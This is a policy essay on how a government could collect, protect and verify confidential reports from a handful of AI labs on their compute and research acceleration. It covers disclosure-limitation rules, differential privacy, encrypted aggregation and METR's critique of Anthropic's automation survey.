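When a company refuses, the government has to go to court, as the FTC did. A judge can order the company to file and then fine it more each day until it does. That would probably work on a lab, but the FTC's Line of Business orders took almost three years to get through the appeals court. A new law should require labs to file on time even during a lawsuit, and let them argue separately about what the government may publish. It should also send challenges straight to one court, with a deadline for deciding them.

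### What changes with only five respondents

Labs have already answered one compulsory request. In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b), the same power it used in the 1970s, to order Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to describe their AI investments and partnerships. Its staff published a report a year later. A request to only five companies can therefore still take a long time, although this was a single investigation with a long list of questions. A short form that stays the same every quarter should be faster.

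One company's refusal would distort the results far more than in an ordinary survey. Suppose again that four labs report an acceleration of 1.2 and that Lab E, whose true figure is 3, doesn't file. Statisticians usually assume that a missing company resembles the ones that answered, which here would give an industry average of 1.2 instead of about 1.6. In a survey of 450 companies, the same mistake about one company would change the average by only 0.004. The response rate would be 80%, higher than the R&D survey's, but the government would have no figure for the lab it most needed to know about.

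The lab with the most alarming figure also has the most to lose by reporting it, so officials shouldn't assume that a lab that doesn't report is like the others. An honest statistician would give a range for the industry average, but if Lab E's acceleration could be anything from 1 to 4, that range runs from about 1.2 to 1.8, which is too wide to be much use to a government. Annual reports and share-offering documents might help officials estimate a missing lab's spending, but not its acceleration. If a lab files two months late, the average is just as uncertain for those two months. Supervisors still learn something from a refusal, because they know which lab refused and can ask why.

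A great advantage of having so few respondents is that the same few officials can talk to all of them. The Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* takes companies an average of 2 hours and 37 minutes, according to its official notice, and most of them never speak to anyone about what a question means. With five labs, officials could spend a week at each before the first filing. They could work through awkward cases, such as a cluster that serves customers by day and runs research agents by night, and write a rule for all five to follow. If a lab later changed its method, they could ask it to recalculate its earlier figures so that the change in accounting wouldn't be mistaken for a change in research.

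Before the first real filing, the labs could do a trial round whose results nobody outside the agency would see or use. The FTC learned enough from its limited survey for 1973 to revise the form. A trial would also show how long the work takes, and a lab that had filed once would find it hard to claim that filing is impossible.

Officials would also have to choose between quick answers and carefully checked ones. The Census Bureau has long encouraged companies to use estimates and to let junior staff answer without waiting for lawyers. In the 1978 case, some companies swore that the numbers they had sent the bureau were too rough to certify as true for the FTC. A lab's lawyers would review any answer that could lead to an inspection, which might take weeks. One solution is to ask for a rough figure two weeks after the quarter ends and a certified one two months later. The law would have to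 protect labs that make honest corrections, or their lawyers would insist on checking the rough figure too.

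## When does a total for a handful of labs expose one of them?

A total for five labs can pass the tests that statistical agencies normally use and still reveal one lab's figure, because those tests assume that a rival knows little beyond its own figure. But labs publish some of their numbers, outsiders estimate others, and anyone can compare this quarter's total with last quarter's. A few rounded, industry-wide totals would still be safe enough to publish, though they could not show whether one lab had pulled far ahead.

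### Three tests for a single total

The simplest test is a minimum number of respondents, usually three. If two companies make up a total, each can subtract its own figure and get the other's. With three, a company that does this gets only the sum of its two rivals' figures. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), a handbook for researchers who use its confidential data, sets the minimum at three. For figures drawn from tax data, the minimum is still three for a national figure but rises to ten for a state, which would rule out a total for California's few labs. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) finds that no number is unambiguously right, since a higher minimum reduces the risk but also makes the statistics less useful.

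A total can expose a company that is much larger than the rest, even when several companies contribute to it. The dominance rule therefore treats a total as unsafe to publish if the largest *n* companies supply more than *k* percent of it. One Agriculture Department agency used a limit of 60% for a single company, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005).

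Limiting only the largest company's share of a total doesn't stop the second-largest from closely estimating the largest's figure. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a European handbook chapter, gives the example of a 100,000 total in which the two largest companies have 50,000 and 49,000. This total would pass a rule that limits the largest share to 90%. But the company with 49,000 can subtract its own figure and conclude that its rival has at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

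The p-percent rule covers this case. If *X* is the total and *x₁* and *x₂* are the two largest figures, the total is unsafe when

*X* − *x₁* − *x₂* < (*p*/100) × *x₁*.

The left side is what all the smaller companies contribute. It is also the error that the second-largest company makes when it subtracts its own figure from the total to estimate the largest. No other company acting alone can make a closer estimate of a rival, so agencies need to check only this pair. Here is the rule with *p* at 15:

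| | Five labs | Three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Units of compute | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 50, 40, 5 |
| Total | 100 | 95 |
| Left after removing the two largest | 30 | 5 |
| Required (15% of the largest) | 6 | 7.5 |
| Second-largest lab's estimate of the largest | 70, or 75% too high | 55, or 10% too high |
| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

The three-lab total has enough respondents, and its largest lab supplies only 53% of it, so it would pass both of the simpler tests.

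The 15% is only an illustration, because agencies keep their real values of *p* secret. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology explains that knowing the value could help a reader work out a hidden figure. Suppose an agency hides a figure so that nobody can estimate it more closely than 20% either way, and a reader works out that it lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the agency used 20%, they can deduce that the figure is 100.

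Withholding a total can also expose a lab. The five-lab total would become unsafe to publish only if the largest lab grew from 40 units to more than 200 while the others stayed the same. So if the government published a total every quarter and then stopped, rivals could guess that one lab had grown much larger than the others.

A total of the real labs' compute would pass the rule. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five labs were using at the end of 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent: OpenAI 1.74, Google DeepMind 1.58, Anthropic 1.19, Meta 1.00 and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62. The three smallest add up to about 2.8 million, more than ten times the 0.26 million that the rule requires.

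### What rivals already know

An agency using the p-percent rule assumes that rivals know very little about the smaller companies, so their guesses could be off by as much as 100%. Under a variant called the pq rule, the agency can assume that rivals can already estimate the smaller companies' combined figure to within *q* percent.

The five labs in the example are Ash (40 units), Birch (30), Cedar (15), Dale (10) and Elm (5). Suppose Birch can tell from data centres and spending reports that the three smallest labs have 30 units between them, give or take 10%. Subtracting those 27 to 33 units and its own 30 from the total of 100, Birch can work out that Ash has between 37 and 43 units, which is within 7.5% of the true figure. If *p* is 15, the total becomes unsafe once Birch can estimate the smaller labs' combined units to within less than 20%.

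For the real labs, the same calculation gives a limit of about 9%. Public estimates are not yet that precise, since Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic alone runs from 0.84 million to 1.72 million. But rivals may know more than the public. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's data centre capacity for its investors. Google and SpaceX rent computing power to Anthropic, so each knows part of a competitor's figure as well as its own.

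### When some labs publish their own figures

Suppose the government publishes the total of 100, and Ash, Cedar and Elm each publish their own figures, which add up to 60. Birch can subtract those 60 units and its own 30 from the total and learn that Dale has exactly 10. Dale can work out Birch's figure the same way, though neither lab agreed to reveal its figure.

Raising the minimum number of respondents would not solve the problem. SDCTools describes a hypothetical total for 100 companies, 99 of which have to publish their figures because they are listed on the stock market. Anyone could work out the last company's figure by subtraction. Preventing that would require a minimum of 101, which would make most business statistics impossible to publish.

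A better safeguard is to subtract the public figures, then test what remains. In the example, that leaves 40 units from two labs, which is unsafe. Later disclosures are harder to guard against, because a government could publish a total in May and be unable to take it back when a lab releases its own figure for the same quarter in August.

They would have to test each total as if the labs most likely to publish their own figures had already done so. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic now has shareholders to inform. With both removed, the total for the other three would still pass, since 0.62 million chips would be left and only 0.24 million are required. If one of those three then published its figure, the other two could each work out the other's.

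A lab could therefore expose its rivals' figures by publishing its own. Forbidding this would be unwise, since outsiders get most of their information from what labs publish voluntarily. The government could instead publish totals only for figures that every lab keeps private. If a figure is harmless enough to publish company by company, the law could require every lab to publish it, and the total would not need protection.

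Labs can also consent to publication. Several US agencies, including the Census Bureau, accepted such waivers in 2005. In the three-lab example, both large labs would have to agree. If only the lab with 50 units agreed, it could still subtract its own figure from the total of 95 and learn that the lab with 40 had at most 45. If both agreed, only the lab with 5 units would need protection, and neither large lab could closely estimate its figure from the total alone.

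### Comparing one total with another

If a sixth lab joins and the total rises from 100 to 108 while the other five labs' figures stay the same, readers can tell that the newcomer has 8 units. Real labs' figures rarely stay the same, which makes the newcomer's share harder to work out. If the new total is 128 and readers think the original five grew by 15% to 25%, they can tell only that the newcomer has between 3 and 13 units. But if the government also published the growth of the original five, readers could calculate the newcomer's exact figure.

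The Census Bureau calls the difference between two overlapping groups an "implicit sample". This leftover group has to pass the same tests, even if one of the two groups appeared in an earlier release, and a single new lab can never pass them. The government could leave new labs out of the published total until three can be added together, but the total would then omit a young lab that was growing very fast.

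A change at an existing lab can be just as revealing. Suppose Dale starts a big training run and its use rises from 10 units to 34, while the other labs' use stays the same. The new total of 124 easily passes the p-percent rule. But each of the other labs knows that its own use was flat, so its rivals must have used the extra 24 units, and news of a large new data centre may suggest which one did. Officials should test the change as well as the total. Here the whole change comes from one lab, so they should not publish a total exact enough to show it.

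Corrections cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose labs send a rough figure two weeks after the quarter ends and a certified one later. If only one lab changes its figure, anyone who sees both totals can subtract one from the other to get that lab's correction, so the government should keep the rough totals internal.

Two governments could also expose a lab if readers can combine the totals they publish. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) describe this risk for the US quarterly census of jobs and wages in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states can each publish from the same data, and a reader who combines a federal release with one state's release might uncover figures that another state is protecting. For example, the European Commission might publish a total for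 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four labs that signed the safety part of its code of practice. If the US government published the same total with Meta included, anyone could get Meta's figure by subtraction. The two governments would need to agree on which labs to count.

### Why breakdowns force further gaps

Suppose the government divides the labs' 100 units by use: 60 for training and experiments, 10 for internal inference and 30 for serving customers. One lab uses 8.5 of the 10 units for internal inference, and the other four use 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the two largest amounts, only 0.5 remains, which is less than the required 1.3, so the government has to withhold the total for internal inference.

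That isn't enough, because a reader can subtract 60 and 30 from 100. The government has to withhold a second figure, such as the 30 for customers, so that readers learn only that the two hidden figures add up to 40. Statisticians call this secondary or complementary suppression. Here it would hide a harmless figure about customers along with the best sign that one lab was automating its research much faster than the others.

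The government also could not divide the five labs into two groups, for example by whether they belong to a larger technology company, because one group would have at most two members. If the government withheld that group's total, readers could calculate it by subtracting the other group's total from the overall total. Two groups of three would require six labs, and each group would still have to pass the p-percent rule.

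Larger tables require more figures to be withheld. In a 16-figure example from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, six figures are unsafe. Withholding at least two figures in every row and column isn't enough, because a reader can still recover an unsafe one by adding two rows and subtracting two columns. The version that works withholds 9 of the 16. Webb and colleagues report that about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in the jobs and wages census are missing for such reasons. They add that even this protects only against readers who use simple algebra and have no outside data. It would not reliably protect against an AI lab studying its competitors, which would have outside data.

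### Averages, medians and maxima

An average is no safer than a total, because anyone who knows there are five labs can multiply it by five. An average of acceleration figures can be less safe than the p-percent rule suggests. Take again four labs at 1.2 and one at 3, whose figures add up to 7.8. A lab that reported 1.2 knows that the other four add up to 6.6. If it assumes that AI isn't slowing down research at any of them, so that each figure is at least 1, it can work out that none is above 3.6. That is only 20% more than the true maximum of 3. Officials should therefore apply the p-percent rule only to the part of each figure above 1.

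Weighting by compute adds another risk. If one lab has 90% of the compute, the weighted average is close to that lab's own figure. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recommends testing the weights, which here are each lab's compute.

A median of five figures is worse, because it is always one lab's actual figure. In the example it is Cedar's 15, and outside estimates could easily show which lab is in the middle. The Census Bureau typically replaces a median with the mean of at least 11 values around it, and it won't release a maximum or minimum unless it is drawn from at least 11 values. Five labs are too few to meet either condition, so the maximum, which an early-warning system needs most, has to stay with the officials who receive the reports.

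A count of the labs above some threshold may reveal less, depending on the count. If the government announced that one lab had an acceleration above 2, many readers would guess Anthropic, given METR's published estimate. A count of none or all five would reveal whether each lab was above the threshold.

### What the government could publish

Rounding helps with most of these problems. If the government rounds the five-lab total to the nearest 10, a published total of 100 could mean anything from 95 to 105. When Ash, Cedar and Elm publish their own figures, Birch can then place Dale only between 5 and 15, while Dale can place Birch between 25 and 35, a margin of about 17% either way. Because rounding protects small labs much better than large ones, the government should round coarsely enough to protect the largest lab whose figure is still secret.

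Rounding also fits current policy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* made "coarsening", which includes rounding, grouping and ranges, the preferred method for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It bans random noise and lets them withhold figures only as a last resort. The order would apply if the Census Bureau published the labs' totals, but it does not mention CAISSI. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* notes that agencies have generally combined coarsening with other methods instead of using it as the main defence. With five labs, coarsening would certainly also need rules about which totals to publish at all.

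Three figures look safe enough to publish once a year, for a fixed group of labs and without any breakdown by company type or place:

- total research compute, rounded to the nearest tenth or more coarsely
- the ratio of internal to external inference for all the labs together, rounded, unless one lab dominates either part
- the simple average acceleration, rounded to the nearest half

Officials would still have to test each figure every year against the labs' publications and earlier totals. The public could learn from these figures that the industry's research compute had roughly tripled, or that labs' internal use of AI was growing faster than their customers' use. That would be enough to check broad claims about whether the industry is speeding up.

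The figures would not show where the speed-up was happening. The published average would be 1.5 whether all five labs were at 1.5 or four were at 1.2 and one was at 2.7.

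## Can added noise or encrypted computation protect so few companies?

Random noise strong enough to hide one lab among five would make their average useless. Encrypted computation works better, because it lets labs add up their figures without showing them to anyone. But the total can still expose a lab, and officials could not find out which lab was behind an alarming result. For public figures from five labs, cruder methods such as publishing wide bands work better than noise or encryption.

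### How differential privacy works

An agency can protect respondents by adding a random amount, called noise, to a statistic before publishing it. Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, is a way to calculate how much noise to add. Unlike the p-percent rule, it doesn't require the agency to guess what rivals already know.

Take two sets of reports, A and B, that are identical except for one respondent's figure. A method of publishing is differentially private if, for every result the agency might publish,

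P(result, given A) ≤ e^ε × P(result, given B).

Here P means probability, e is about 2.718, and the agency chooses ε (epsilon). The limit must hold for every such pair, whichever of the two is called A. When epsilon is small, changing one respondent's report barely changes the probability that the agency publishes any given result, so the result reveals little about that respondent.

Suppose a rival thinks Lab E's figure is equally likely to be 0 or 100. If epsilon is 1, the published result can shift those odds to at most 2.7 to 1, which would make the rival 73% sure. That limit holds even if the rival knows every other lab's figure.

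The usual way to meet the guarantee is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on either side. Its width depends on how far one respondent could move the result. If that distance is Δ, the noise has a standard deviation (its typical size) of

√2 × Δ / ε.

One person barely changes a count of millions, so a national total needs very little noise to hide any individual. When the Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, users of data on small places and populations worried about it most, according to Quinterno (2026) in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*. The same concern would apply to data on only five labs.

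### Why five labs are too few

Suppose each of five labs reports the share of its research tasks that AI completes alone, from 0 to 100%, and the government publishes the average with noise added. A lab that goes from 0 to 100 moves the average by 20 points, so at an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 points. If the true average is 50%, the published figure has about an 8% chance of falling below 0 or above 100.

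| Epsilon | Typical noise, 5 labs | Typical noise, 500 companies | Most that a rival's odds can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 113 points | 1.1 points | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 28 points | 0.3 points | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 7 points | 0.07 points | 55 times |
| 9.4 | 3 points | 0.03 points | 12,000 times |

Noise of 3 points would leave the average useful, but it requires an epsilon of 9.4. In the worst case, where a rival is trying to tell a share of 0 from 100, that epsilon lets the rival's odds change by a factor of about 12,000, compared with only 2.6 for telling 40 from 50. A rival that already knew the other four figures could estimate the fifth with a typical error of 15 points. An epsilon of 9.4 therefore gives some protection, but not enough to hide whether a lab's share is nearer 20% or 80%, which is the most sensitive information about that share.

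Research acceleration has no natural maximum, so the government would have to choose one before it could calculate how much noise to add. If it chose 5, a lab whose research had sped up eightfold would be counted as 5. Figures would then run from 1 to 5, and the noise at an epsilon of 1 would be about 1.1, so a true average of 1.6 could easily come out as 0.5 or 2.7.

Better mathematics would not solve this problem, because differential privacy limits how much any one respondent can affect what readers see, and an early-warning system has to show when one respondent has changed. If four labs stay at 20% and the fifth goes from 20% to 100%, the average rises by 16 points. At an epsilon of 1, that rise is little more than half the size of the typical noise.

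Publishing quarterly weakens the protection because the epsilons of separate releases add up. Four releases at an epsilon of 1 have a combined epsilon of 4, which lets a rival's odds change by a factor of up to 55 in a year. After five years the combined epsilon is 20 and the odds can change by a factor of up to about 485 million, which is no protection. To keep the year's total at 1, the government would have to use an epsilon of 0.25 each quarter, which would typically add 113 points of noise on a 100-point scale. Reusing the same random number every quarter would not help, because readers could subtract one quarter's average from the next to cancel the noise and find the exact change.

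### Methods made for business data

Statistical agencies have also developed a gentler kind of noise for company data. The agency gives each company a secret factor, say 0.9 or 1.1, and multiplies the company's figure by it before adding up the figures. In a total over hundreds of companies, the factors nearly cancel out. If one company dominates the total, the total is off by nearly the same percentage as that company's figure. The agency keeps each company's factor the same every period, so growth rates stay roughly right and nobody can remove the noise by averaging several releases.

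Secret factors do little to hide a sudden change, however. Take the five invented labs from the discussion of totals: Ash (40 units of compute), Birch (30), Cedar (15), Dale (10) and Elm (5). Dale starts a training run and goes from 10 units to 34, while the others stay the same. Here is what the government would publish under each method:

| Method | Before the run | During the run | What rivals learn about the change |
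|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 100 | 124 | It was 24 units |
| Differential privacy (epsilon 1, at most 100 units per lab) | 100, with typical noise of 141 | 124, with typical noise of 141 | Almost nothing |
| Secret factors (1.1 for Ash and Dale, 0.9 for the rest) | 100 | 126.4 | It was roughly 24 to 29 units |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 100 | 120 | It was between 10 and 30 units |
| Wide bands | 50 to 150 | 50 to 150 | The total is still in the band |
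| Notice when the total passes 150 | Not passed | Not passed | The total is still below 150 |
| One-year delay | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | It was 24 units, a year later |

The bands and the notice protect Dale well, but they also hide from the public that the industry's compute grew by almost a quarter. Bands can also mislead near their edges. A rise from 149 to 151 would look like a jump, while a rise from 51 to 149, nearly a tripling, would look like no change. The government should set the bands in advance so that nobody suspects it of drawing them to hide or exaggerate a change.

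Under a 2015 surveillance law, American technology companies may publish the number of secret national-security orders they have received only as a range, such as 0 to 499, and for most kinds of order only after six months. A company must also leave its first order for a new service out of the count for 540 days, so that a sudden rise doesn't reveal that the government has begun watching the service. A similar rule could keep a new lab out of the labs' published total until its arrival was no longer recent.

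Of these methods, only delay can make exact, company-level data safe to publish. The Federal Reserve waits about two years after each loan to name the banks that borrow from its emergency lending window, because naming them immediately could start a run on a struggling bank. A lab's total compute from two years ago would be similarly harmless to publish, though a training method from then might not be.

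The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models above a compute threshold, but not how much compute each one used. A similar notice that at least one lab had passed an acceleration of 3 would give the public more information than an average could, without naming the lab. Readers might still guess which lab it was. To prevent that with differential privacy, the government would have to publish the wrong answer some of the time. With an epsilon of 1, the notice would be wrong 27% of the time, or about once a year if it were published quarterly.

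### The dispute over noise in official statistics

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 gives no reason for banning noise, but Quinterno reports that Census officials have since offered two. They say noise erodes trust because the advanced methods are hard to explain, and that the department has decided accuracy matters more than detail about small places. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) extends the ban beyond differential privacy to synthetic data and to swapping, in which the bureau exchanges similar households' records between places.

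Business statistics have relied less on noise than population statistics have. Most of the Census Bureau's economic indicators withhold figures that could reveal a company's data, so the ban does not affect them. The Quarterly Financial Report, a survey of company finances that the bureau took over from the FTC in 1983, used noise but will go back to withholding figures. The bureau is looking for a way to replace the noise in County Business Patterns, its local counts of businesses and jobs. Some job statistics built from state records will keep their noise for now because the bureau's agreements with the states require it.

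The ban could remove a lot of detail from the bureau's published data. In the bureau's own simulation, only 10% of the data it now publishes in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators could be published without noise, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, said coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". The department replied that the order would help maintain public confidence in the data.

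Data users also dispute the claim about accuracy. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) argues that modern methods often distort results less than rounding does. In August the bureau indefinitely delayed the year's first results from the American Community Survey, its main yearly survey of households, while it worked out how to comply with the ban. In September more than 100 organisations asked the Commerce Secretary to postpone the ban, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026).

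The critics have a good case for surveys of millions of households, where a little noise can protect people in thousands of small groups, but their case is much weaker for five labs. Rounding the labs' average to the nearest 10 points causes a typical error of 2.9 points, about the same as Laplace noise at an epsilon of 9.4. But rounding is never off by more than 5 points, while the noise would exceed that about one time in ten. Rounding is also much easier to explain to a lab's lawyers.

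A government that still wanted to add noise might be able to. The order exempts work that the Census Bureau does for paying clients, as long as the work uses no data collected under the bureau's own confidentiality law or the similar law for surveys of foreign investment. The ban would probably not apply if CAISSI paid the bureau to survey the labs under a CIPSEA pledge instead.

### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

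In all the methods so far, an agency holds each lab's true figure. With secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's figures.

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar want to know their total compute. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 140 becomes 40. Each lab picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then chooses a third so that the three add up to its own figure. It keeps one of these shares and sends one to each of the other labs:

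| | Share held by Ash | Share held by Birch | Share held by Cedar | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's figure | 73 | 18 | 49 | 40 |
| Birch's figure | 62 | 97 | 71 | 30 |
| Cedar's figure | 8 | 51 | 56 | 15 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 43 | 66 | 76 | 85 |

Each lab adds up the shares it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums are 43, 66 and 76, which add up to 185. Dropping the first digit leaves 85, the correct total of 40, 30 and 15.

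Ash has seen one of Birch's shares, 62, but learns nothing from it about Birch's figure, because Birch could have picked 62 whatever that figure was. If the extra digits were kept, an unusually large or small share could hint at the size of the figure. Ash can still work out from the total that Birch and Cedar have 45 units between them. If Ash and Birch combine their figures, they can work out Cedar's exactly, and no encryption can prevent that.

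### The Boston wage gap project

Boston has used this kind of calculation since 2015 to measure pay gaps. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a body set up by the city's mayor, had persuaded companies to agree in principle to contribute payroll data. But the companies feared legal trouble if they handed the data over, and no outside organisation would risk holding it. Researchers at Boston University proposed a calculation that didn't require anyone to take that risk. According to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), it took two years to put into use, partly because companies needed a lot of reassurance about an unfamiliar method.

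Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage* describes the method. Each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. The company sends the disguised totals to a server at the university and the random numbers to a separate organisation, which adds up those from all the companies. Subtracting that sum from the sum of the disguised totals leaves the true total for all the companies. Companies need only a spreadsheet and a web browser, and can submit at any time during a session of about two weeks.

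The 114 companies that took part in 2017 had 166,705 employees, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that for every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gap between men and women was wider than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated.

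The project is still running. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations contributed 125,000 employee records for 2025. The pay gap between men and women fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents, while the gap between white employees and employees of colour grew from 27 cents to 31. Men's pay dropped, but the researchers could not tell why from their data, and they could not open an individual company's records to find out.

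Massachusetts requires employers with at least 100 workers to report pay data, and Boston University built an encrypted system for these reports that also adds a little noise during the calculation. The project leader estimates in the university's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* that only about 30 to 40% of employers took part in the first year. Encryption made companies willing to join the original project, but it evidently does not get most to file.

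Lapets and colleagues also ran a much smaller project in which nine companies reported what they spent with minority-owned businesses. The software rejected one company's entry because it was above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team raised the limit without seeing anyone's figures, but the rejection had already revealed that one company's number was above the original limit. This did no harm, because anyone could have inferred it from that company's public earnings reports. A similar rejection might reveal a secret if an AI lab entered an unexpectedly large compute figure.

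### What encryption would not solve for labs

Encrypted computation would prevent many past confidentiality failures. If the government never holds the labs' figures, hackers can't steal them from it, and a future Congress can't open its files. In the Boston design, though, the two organisations could recover any company's figures by combining what they hold. Himmelsbach and colleagues explain that the protection depends on the organisations' reputations and legal liability. Those are weak safeguards if a court or a new law orders both to cooperate. Labs would be safer if each held a share itself, as in the three-lab example, or if the operators deleted everything after each session.

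The total could expose a lab just as an ordinary published total could. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) uses the Boston project to calculate how much of an attacker's uncertainty about one contributor's salary is removed by learning the average. Keeping the loss below 5% required at least five participants besides the attacker and the target, and keeping it to 1% required 24. Even the 5% standard would therefore require seven labs in total, and with five labs there are only three besides the attacker and the target. Rival labs also know far more about each other than the attacker in this model, who knows only how salaries generally vary.

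Repeating the calculation adds to the risk, because encryption does not stop anyone from subtracting one total from another after a lab drops out.

Officials would also lose most of their ability to correct mistakes. In Boston, a company that notices its own error can resubmit while the session is open, but nobody else can see that the figure looks wrong. Officials would see only the combined total, so they could not tell if the labs had classified overnight agent runs differently. They also could not ask a new question after seeing the result, because Boston's operators have to set the questions before each session. A lab could also deliberately enter a false figure, since encryption does not prove that an input is true.

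The most serious problem for early warning is that officials could not follow up on an alarming figure with the lab that reported it. If they saw only an average of about 1.6, they could not tell that Lab E was at 3. They would have to question every lab, and Lab E could give the same answers as the rest.

A more elaborate calculation could compare each lab's figure with a threshold and name only the labs that exceeded it. That would show officials which labs to look at first while keeping the other labs' figures secret. But if the threshold were 3, Lab E could avoid being named by falsely entering 2.9, and officials would have no report from it to check against its records.

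## How could a government check what it is told?

A government could detect large amounts of unreported computing power by comparing a lab's report with the lab's own records and its suppliers' sales. Figures that are true but misleading are harder to detect. The speedup from AI is the hardest figure to check, because even the researchers themselves misjudge it. More thorough checks also reveal more of the lab's secrets to examiners.

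### Why a lab might bend its figures

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A lab selling shares or coding tools also has a motive to overstate it, since a high figure makes its products look effective. It might even report a small speedup to officials and a large one to investors. Examiners could compare the two statements and ask the lab to explain the difference. Misleading investors can be securities fraud, so the lab could not easily dismiss the larger figure as a sales pitch.

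A lab can change the ratio of internal inference to customer use that it reports, without lying, by classifying its compute differently. Suppose it uses 30 units of compute to serve customers and 10 for internal inference, a ratio of 33%. Four of those 10 units power agents that run experiments. If the lab counts those four as experimentation, the ratio falls to 20%. The lab also uses 12 units to have models write training data for future models. If it counts those 12 as internal inference and leaves the agents there too, the ratio rises to 73%. All three ratios are defensible unless the reporting form defines where such work belongs.

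The choice of baseline matters just as much. If AI now makes research twice as fast as it would be with no AI, and last year's models already made it 1.6 times as fast, the gain since last year is only a factor of 1.25. A lab could report either 2 or 1.25 as its acceleration. It could also report that people approve everything its agents do, although Chan and colleagues note that such approval may be perfunctory.

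### The survey behind Anthropic's February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model scored near the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* could criticise that survey in detail because Anthropic had given METR the questions.

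The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as those who put it at 45%, and a 45% chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk. The wording may also have influenced the answers. The introduction described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

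Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer, so Anthropic followed up with them. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can make the result look safer but not more dangerous.

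METR also rejected a step in the argument, because a model that cannot replace a researcher might still do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction, and that alone could speed up research enormously. METR judged the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science.

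METR wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to clarify that an employee had not answered and to add that the question assumed only "modest" improvements. These corrections would not fix the answer options or the small sample. METR recommended offering an answer such as "<1% chance", using neutral wording and surveying more people, as Anthropic had in its March poll about Mythos Preview.

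A government could require labs to file the questionnaire with the results and report how many answers changed after a follow-up. That would reveal almost nothing about a lab's research, and it would have exposed most of these faults.

### How well people judge their own speed

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and better questions would not fix that. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

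METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later results probably understate the speed-up, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, so the experiment missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

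Models have improved so much since then that none of these numbers describes a lab today. The first experiment still matters because the programmers misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

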